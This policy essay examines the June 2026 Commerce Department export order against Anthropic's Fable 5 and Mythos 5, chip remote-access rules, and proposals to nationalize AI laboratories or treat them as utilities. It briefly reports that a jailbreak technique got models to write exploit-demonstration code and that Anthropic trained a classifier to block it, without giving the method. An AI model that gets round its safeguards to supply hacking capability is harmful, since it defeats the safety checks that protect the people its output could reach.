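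By June 30 Anthropic had learned that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, the ban did not deprive a hostile state of anything shown in Amazon's report.

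This is fairly good evidence, despite coming from an interested party, because Anthropic named the models and outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has described its own evidence only in general terms. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, found both the company's old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

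The evidence does not settle whether officials were right to worry about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a broad enough bypass of Fable's safeguards could give the public Mythos's hacking skills. No one had found such a bypass by June 30, but Anthropic says that developers probably can't make any model immune to jailbreaks. If that risk justifies the order, it also justifies similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Writing in Lawfare, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for such controls.

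The repair that Amodei is said to have refused took longer than 90 minutes, so the demand on the afternoon of June 12 to fix the model or withdraw it was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

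### Does using a model export it?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

The letter's text became public only on June 16, through Bloomberg. Rozenshtein, writing the day before, had to guess at the legal basis and thought it "facially plausible". Several lawyers who commented later were more critical. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

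The government's case is easiest to make for model weights. Giving a foreigner direct access to them is probably a release of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees.

The EAR define technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not say what item Anthropic's models were required for. He also restricted the models themselves, although Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

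A rule limited to weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers but hardly any of its customers. Rozenshtein observes that the government could have locked out some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

Commerce could restrict customers only if remote use counted as exporting or releasing the model, and its own guidance suggests that it does not. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Fable 5 customers see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

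Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival with access to a model can distill it, which means training a copy on the model's answers. With enough answers, the rival could gradually gain some of what it would get at once from the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot session one. The analogy is weaker for a laboratory that runs millions of queries through fake accounts,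 but a rule against such a laboratory would not need to cover ordinary users abroad, such as an accountant in Denmark.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and frontier models are the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This argument explains well why officials would want the power, but it does not show that Congress gave it to them.

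Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, as calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers, though few companies would risk doing so while Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items that the EAR already cover. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It also suggests that BIS lacks this power now, but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that an AI model is an item under the EAR.

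Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. Each answer clearly reaches the user, and an answer needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools might itself count as technology. The Law Reform Institute made a similar argument about munitions data in chatbot answers.

The theory is sound enough, but it does not match the order. Lutnick restricted the two models by name and did not mention their outputs or say which controlled items those outputs would help someone build. Answers no one has requested yet are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. The theory could support a licence requirement for certain kinds of answer. To justify banning all other answers too, including recipes and tax advice, Commerce would have to prove the disputed claim that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

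The order also fits poorly with the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22, which concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used the rule to restrict foreign persons in general, so a Norwegian hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence service did. Under the EAR, foreign persons are people who are not citizens or lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere.

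Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Commerce could respond that a company that can't identify its users can't keep Chinese officers out just by blocking access from China. That is a reasonable argument for a broad order, though Lutnick did not make it in his letter.

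The ECRA section on emerging technologies is not tied to particular countries, so it might have filled this gap, but it requires an interagency and public notice process. On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities.

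Anthropic had a possible defence in section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts software that its maker has distributed widely. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download would have a strong claim to this exemption. Anthropic's claim was weaker because its customers never received a copy of Fable 5.

But Commerce could not easily have made that objection. If letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released it to the general public three days before the letter. If it does not, the letter did not apply to most customers. Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. A constitutional argument also supports the exemption, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

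Another possible legal basis for the order was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Mayer Brown's less drastic proposal is for BIS to define the worrying abilities in technical terms and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category, so that every developer would know the standard. This would be clearly better than a private letter to one company, but BIS would still need to explain how a customer who receives only a model's answers has received the model itself.

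### The lawsuit and the House hearing

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion had built its platform around Fable 5, and its complaint claimed a contractual right to use the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials.

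Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided any of this. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because the court didn't rule, Commerce can use the same theory again, and cloud companies can still cite three advisory opinions that contradict it.

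Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. This explanation does not obviously answer the four members' question, which was about the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

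Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job.

The president's June executive order had set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how officials could make the next laboratory take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already called the letter to Anthropic the mandatory preclearance regime that the executive order disclaimed. Kessler's answer makes that criticism harder to dismiss, because a company deciding whether to volunteer will remember what happened to Fable 5.

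Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

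Four months later BIS published a general rule about remote access, but it covers chips. Under earlier rules, an American company needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a business headquartered in China, even for that business's data centre in Malaysia. But the Chinese business could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts that arrangement. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

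An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. This measure combines how many operations a chip can do each second with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 scores a little under 16,000, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity of connected sites, so a data centre can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

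The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre in Japan switches from Japanese customers to a large Chinese one, the switch can count as a new transfer of the chips and require a licence, even though no hardware has moved. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

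BIS separately added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement if they meet reporting conditions. Morrison Foerster expects that data centre operators will have to check who ultimately owns their customers, and thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals are open to dispute. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

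BIS wrote the rule to cover specified hardware, mainly ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, and related software and technology, so it applies to chips but not to models. Shipping a chip abroad is an export on any reading of the law, so BIS could make the licence depend on what the buyer would do with the chip, including renting it out, without claiming that the renting was itself an export. A model running in Texas involves no shipment to which BIS could attach a condition, and the same rule deleted the only list entry written for model weights.

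Under the November rule, a company in Shanghai that wants to rent 1,000 H200 chips in Osaka has to find a data centre with a licence. The rule does not apply if the company instead pays an American laboratory for answers from a model running in Texas. To block this, Commerce would need another letter like the one to Anthropic, or a new law.

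## The case for public ownership of AI laboratories

Export controls limit who can receive a model but leave the laboratory that made it in private hands. Some critics think private ownership is itself the problem. They argue that frontier AI should belong to the public if it is as dangerous or as valuable as its makers say. The United States has taken over private industries before, using legal forms that differed greatly in how much the government controlled and what the owners received.

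### Danger and value

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He takes much of his evidence from the industry, including an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is more than 10%. Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, which he says would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

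He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. His main argument, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that the companies either believe their own warnings and are risking other people's lives, or are exaggerating to attract investors and should not be trusted with the technology. Three days later Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called this "a sovereignty question" and said the owners should get nothing.

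Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont bases his case more on AI's value. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, reports that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The proceeds would go into a fund of nearly $7 trillion run by an independent commission. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, adds that an initial 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country about $1,000, and that the commission could block company decisions that hurt the public. For a 50% tax to raise that much, the companies would have to be worth about $14 trillion in total, so the tax would have to cover far more than OpenAI and Anthropic.

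In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose rescuing the laboratories, which they argue would be worth keeping for the public even if their business failed. Models are costly to train and soon out of date, and according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), they also worry that open Chinese models only months behind will push prices down. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 in the largest stock market debut ever.

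Ackerman's and the senator's arguments support different remedies. A dividend would not reduce the risk that Hubinger puts at 10%, and a government can control releases without taking a share of the profits. Only the senator's bill tries to provide both a dividend and control over releases.

### The case against

Adam Thierer makes the fullest case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which rival firms try ideas and most of the bad ones fail. A government that co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which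 technical approaches to develop. Thierer would instead address the risks through general regulation and the profits through broad taxes.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned with how emergency powers grow. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) writes that a law for wartime mobilisation has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. Grabow is not writing about AI ownership, but the Act is the statute that Ackerman calls "the lever of victory". A president who used it to take over a laboratory would set a precedent that the next president might use to take over a different industry.

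Thierer's point about discovery is persuasive against a government that picks products, but weaker against one that holds a few shares and never votes them. It also doesn't answer Ackerman directly, because competition shows what customers will buy, but it isn't obvious how it could show how much risk of catastrophe the public will accept. Thierer's better answer is general regulation, because a law against a dangerous release costs far less than buying the company to prevent one.

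### Buying or accepting shares

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that nationalization often starts with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts, and rarely with a seizure. An equity stake is the mildest form of ownership. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised but not yet paid. The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which does not expressly mention taking shares in return.

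Intel's managers still run the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Existing shareholders received no payment and were left with a smaller share of the company, though Intel did get its grant money. The government's stake has no end date and has been very profitable on paper. betterthanrandom, in *Wind of change*, puts the purchase price at $20.47 a share and a later market price at around $120.

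In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar idea, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would let people share directly in AI's growth, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. By July, the company was in early talks about a 5% government stake, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a deal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

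A company that gives its shares away has no claim for compensation, so a donation is legally much simpler than a seizure. Stan points out that no mechanism for such a donation exists yet. Even if an agency could accept the shares, it could not send the dividends to citizens without an act of Congress, because the Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved.

### Conservatorship

In a conservatorship, a government official takes over the powers of a company's directors and shareholders while the company stays in business. The best-known example is the conservatorship of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2008 Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and let it appoint itself conservator. The agency did so in September, as losses on home loans threatened to bankrupt both companies.

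The agency replaced the chief executives and left most of the staff in place. Shareholders kept their shares but lost their votes and dividends. The Treasury promised the companies enough money to stay solvent, and in return took senior shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary stock for almost nothing. For several years from 2013, it collected nearly all their profits. Officials described the arrangement as temporary, but it was still in place in 2025.

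No statute allows a conservatorship for an AI laboratory, so Congress would have to pass one that defines what triggers the conservatorship. The main trigger for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was financial weakness, which accountants can measure. A trigger based on danger, such as a model's ability to break into hardened networks, would be harder to define, and a profitable laboratory would have a strong incentive to contest it.

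### Temporary operation

The government has also run whole industries during a war and then given them back. By late 1917, congestion on the eastern railroads was holding up supplies for the war in Europe. President Wilson took control of the railroads that December under a 1916 army appropriations law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, became director general. Railroad officers mostly kept running the trains but now answered to McAdoo's Railroad Administration.

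Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government paid each railroad a yearly sum based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, so owners collected a fairly normal peacetime return whatever happened to traffic. The government lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement. Railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners on March 1, 1920.

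The government controlled telephones and telegraphs for a shorter time. A joint resolution of Congress in July 1918 let Wilson take them over, and he put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge from August 1. Burleson had long wanted the Post Office to own both networks. AT&T's managers still ran the telephone company day to day, and his agreement with AT&T covered its interest payments and usual dividend. He then raised rates, which made public ownership less popular. Congress ended federal control on July 31, 1919.

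In both cases Congress had authorised the takeover in advance, the existing managers stayed and the owners did reasonably well. The government also took over an entire industry, so an unhappy engineer could not leave for a private railroad.

### Full ownership

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went furthest toward public ownership, giving a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private firms could not own a reactor of significant size or patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The Act also imposed strict secrecy.

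The government hired contractors to run most of the nuclear program, including General Electric at the Hanford plutonium works and the University of California at Los Alamos. The 1946 Act promised just compensation to anyone whose property the commission took, but there were few owners to pay because the wartime Manhattan Project had built the industry with public money. Private investors, by contrast, have already built the AI laboratories, so copying the Act today would mean buying them out.

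Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, when it wanted companies to develop nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act let private firms build and own reactors under a federal licence. The government kept title to the nuclear fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of that too. By then, licensing had replaced public ownership on the civilian side.

### Could a president seize a laboratory without Congress?

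In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Company presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and less than two months after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

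Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

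Congress has passed no law authorising a president to take over an AI laboratory in an emergency, such as after one of its models causes a serious cyberattack. If it had, Jackson's test would strongly favour the president, and the laboratory would mostly be left to argue about compensation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but a draft bill gives the president no legal authority.

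The president's lawyers would therefore look for an older statute. Ackerman chose the Defense Production Act, which once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A surviving section of the 1948 draft law is more promising. It lets a president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces and, if the owner refuses to supply them, take over and operate the plant. A model made specially for the military might qualify, but one that anyone can subscribe to probably doesn't. No court has decided whether a laboratory counts as a "plant" under this section.

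Without a statute, the government would argue that Congress has been silent and that the emergency justified acting before Congress did. The laboratory would reply that Congress has regulated seizure in detail, and that a president who ignores its conditions is acting against its will. The laboratory has the better argument, since Truman lost on much the same point during a war. Congress could strengthen that argument by debating and rejecting a power to seize laboratories. A bill that dies in committee is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

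### What the owners would receive

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, so American courts would require payment even if Congress voted for confiscation. Ackerman wrote his follow-up partly because readers had mistaken his plan for a bailout, and one had told him that France paid large sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s.

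Compensation is normally the market value on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner has lost, which may be less than what the government gains. A laboratory would not be entitled to more money just because the army badly needed its model.

Anthropic now has a public share price, so the cost of taking it into public ownership can be estimated. The company sold its shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). They closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the whole company at about $1.75 trillion at that price, but Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion on the same day. On December 3 the price reached $118.855, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put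 the company's value at $1.57 trillion.

These totals differ because they are based on different numbers of shares. Dividing each total by its share price gives about 18.0 billion shares for the ABC News figure and 13.2 billion for the December one. The larger count probably includes options and other rights to future shares. Singh found in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the prospectus also supported two valuations.

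| Valuation date | Price per share | Bill for 13.2 billion shares | Bill for 18.0 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial offering | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Close on November 19 | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| December 3 | $118.855 | $1.57 trillion | $2.14 trillion |

Even on the lower share count, two weeks of trading would have added about $290 billion to the cost. The December figure of $1.57 trillion is more than a fifth of federal spending in fiscal 2025. A court using the higher count would have to subtract what option holders still owed for their shares. Owners with controlling votes might also demand more than the market price, because the publicly traded shares do not confer control.

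The government would also take on Anthropic's nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments. The share price already reflects these commitments, but investors expect customers to cover the cost. If customers left after a takeover, taxpayers would have to cover it. A threat of seizure could depress the share price before the taking. Courts generally disregard losses caused by the planned taking when setting compensation, though these would be hard to separate from losses caused by ordinary doubts about AI stocks.

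The government owes something closer to rent for a temporary takeover, plus compensation for some lasting damage. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the Army had to compensate an Omaha laundry for any value its customer routes lost because of a wartime takeover. A laboratory's customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, so compensation for lost customers could be large.

The senator's bill tries to avoid compensating shareholders by using a tax, for which the government ordinarily owes no compensation. Shareholders would argue that taking half the stock of a few companies is a seizure, even if the bill calls it a tax. They could also argue that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax quite like this.

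### If the staff left

A government that paid this much would own the weights, the data and the chip contracts, but it could not force the researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, uses a thought experiment to show how a government takeover might unfold. In it, the military first demands an existing model and gets it, but competitors have better ones within a quarter. The military then forces the laboratory to retrain a newer model to stop refusing certain military requests. People work less hard, and a few senior researchers resign. Their teams need reorganising, and investors and customers start to worry. The government eventually controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

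jhallard invented these events, so they are not evidence that a takeover would fail. The essay's real example is Meta, which offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard was writing in early 2026, had still not caught up with the leaders. That suggests that money alone cannot assemble a good team. It is less clear that a good team would fall apart under public ownership. Los Alamos attracted some of the world's best physicists, though many left once the war was over.

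China's government could take over a laboratory much more easily but has mostly held back. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer private firms because a takeover could drive engineers away and slow the work. It expects Washington to leave laboratories private too, but to treat them increasingly like defence contractors.

The effect of researchers leaving a nationalized laboratory depends on why the government wanted it. Their departure does not weaken Ackerman's argument from danger much, because a state can lock up a model or halt a training run without brilliant researchers. It would still have to stop those who left from rebuilding the model elsewhere, which means controlling the other laboratories too. Departures weaken the argument from value much more, because a public fund full of AI shares is worth little if the people who made the companies valuable have gone.

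Staff may also lose this protection over time because, as jhallard points out, laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A government would find it much easier to coerce a laboratory run by 15 executives and a great deal of software than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, because governments know how to replace executives. It might therefore get more by waiting until more of the research is automated.

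### Who would check a government laboratory

Public ownership would give officials safety information that outside inspectors rarely get. As owners, they could read internal test results, question engineers and stop a release without proving anything to a court. Private executives have a strong financial incentive to release early, and Ackerman is right to distrust that incentive.

Public ownership, however, would also give the government a financial reason to allow harmful decisions. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive never to let the companies fail. Under that plan, the commission that could block a harmful decision would also manage a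 fund whose dividends depended on company profits, so blocking a lucrative model could reduce every voter's dividend.

Even a small government stake in an AI laboratory creates a conflict with the laboratory's competitors. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, describes a stake as a signal that the government is on the side of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and will help the company win contracts. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal, also tests frontier models and sent the export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. If Commerce held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic would have good reason to wonder whether the next order was about security.

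In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe, and critics complained that the commission usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But most of the government's own weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's licensing system. The Energy Department largely regulates nuclear safety at those plants itself, and the independent board that Congress created in 1988 to oversee them can only recommend changes.

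## The case for treating AI as a utility

Utility law regulates how a company treats its customers but leaves it in private hands. Writers often confuse this with public ownership. The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026), a column by Mike Dolan of Reuters, calls AI firms "quasi-utilities" but is mostly about the government buying their shares. An electricity company with no government shareholder is still a utility, because a commission approves its prices and it must connect households it would otherwise refuse.

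Most utilities are protected from competitors. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026) describes the arrangement behind about 70% of American electricity and 95% of natural gas deliveries. The government grants a private company a regional monopoly, and in return the company agrees to serve everyone there at prices that a state commission bases on the company's costs. Governments have not granted AI laboratories such monopolies, so the argument for treating them as utilities has to rest on power they already have.

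Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest version of that argument. They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate the lower layers, and application developers depend on them. Those firms can overcharge, favour their own products or copy a customer's idea. Antitrust law deals with such conduct one lawsuit at a time, often years later, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply in advance.

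The idea has spread well beyond law schools. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the largest models to electric infrastructure. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting that intelligence will be "a utility like electricity or water", though this comparison doesn't imply that Altman wants a commission to set OpenAI's prices.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who joins the Senate in January 2027, campaigned on regulating AI firms as utilities. He told Lauren Gibbons that owning half the stock would not help the public if nobody enforced safety rules and a catastrophe followed (Gibbons, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*, 2026). In December he also called for a pause on frontier research (Stanton, *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout*, 2026). His main worry is that AI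 will hurt people, whereas utility law mostly deals with companies that overcharge people or shut them out.

Legislators have worked much more on AI's electricity supply than on classifying AI as a utility. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, counted 27 states with pending bills on how to connect and charge large electricity users, including most modern data centres. Those bills treat a data centre as a utility's customer. No bill to make AI itself a utility had become prominent by early December 2026, though a minor one may exist.

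### From grain elevators to milk

The leading American case on utilities concerned grain storage. In the 1870s, nine firms controlled the 14 large grain elevators in Chicago and agreed on their storage prices every year. Illinois set a maximum price. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the elevators, argued that the limit took their property without due process of law.

The Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed the phrase "affected with a public interest" from a 17th-century English judge's writing on property. Waite reasoned that an owner who devotes property to a use the whole community depends on has to accept some public control over it. Farmers in several states could hardly sell their wheat without paying the elevators.

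For decades afterwards, judges treated Waite's phrase as a test that a business had to meet before a state could set its prices. The Court struck down limits on the resale price of theatre tickets in 1927 and on employment agencies' fees in 1928, because it thought neither business met the test.

The Supreme Court ended that approach in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). In 1933 New York's minimum price for milk was nine cents a quart, and Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts accepted that the dairy trade was not a utility in the usual sense, but held that there was "no closed class" of businesses whose prices a state could regulate. A price law only had to serve a proper purpose and be reasonably related to it.

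Since *Nebbia*, legislators rather than judges have mostly decided which industries need price regulation, so Congress could set prices for AI models without proving that any laboratory is a monopoly. If Congress does nothing, the old test may still matter, because Narechania and Sitaraman think courts could apply some utility duties through the common law. They also think agencies could impose some under existing statutes, but the long fight over broadband suggests that such rules would be easy to challenge.

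### What a utility owes its customers

A utility has to serve anyone in its market who asks and can pay, and it can't discriminate unreasonably between customers. It may charge a factory less per unit than a house if the factory is cheaper to supply, but two similar factories should get the same terms.

Railroads once secretly gave large shippers such as Standard Oil rebates of up to 50%, while farmers paid the full rate, according to *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas et al., 2025). The paper compares these rebates to the free or heavily discounted computing that cloud companies offer AI laboratories. Its main examples are Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and most of the terms are secret.

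A company could evade a duty to serve by quoting an unwelcome customer a prohibitive price. Utilities therefore had to file their prices, called tariffs, with a regulator and charge everyone the published rate. In some industries the regulator also set the rate.

Many utilities need permission to enter a market, usually a certificate that the public needs the new service. They may also need permission to leave, so that a railroad can't abandon a town. An entry rule for AI would protect the existing laboratories from newcomers, and Narechania and Sitaraman do not include one among their utility tools for AI. An exit rule might be more useful. Laboratories regularly retire models, and a hospital that has tested its software with one model can't assume that the replacement will behave the same way. But the laboratory would have to keep running an obsolete model until the regulator let it stop.

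The last duty, separation, limits which other businesses a utility can run. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods they had a stake in, because a railroad that also sold coal had a reason to delay a rival's coal. Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it. They think this would be easier to enforce than a rule of equal treatment, since a regulator can see whether a company owns a forbidden business but has to investigate whether it favours its own services.

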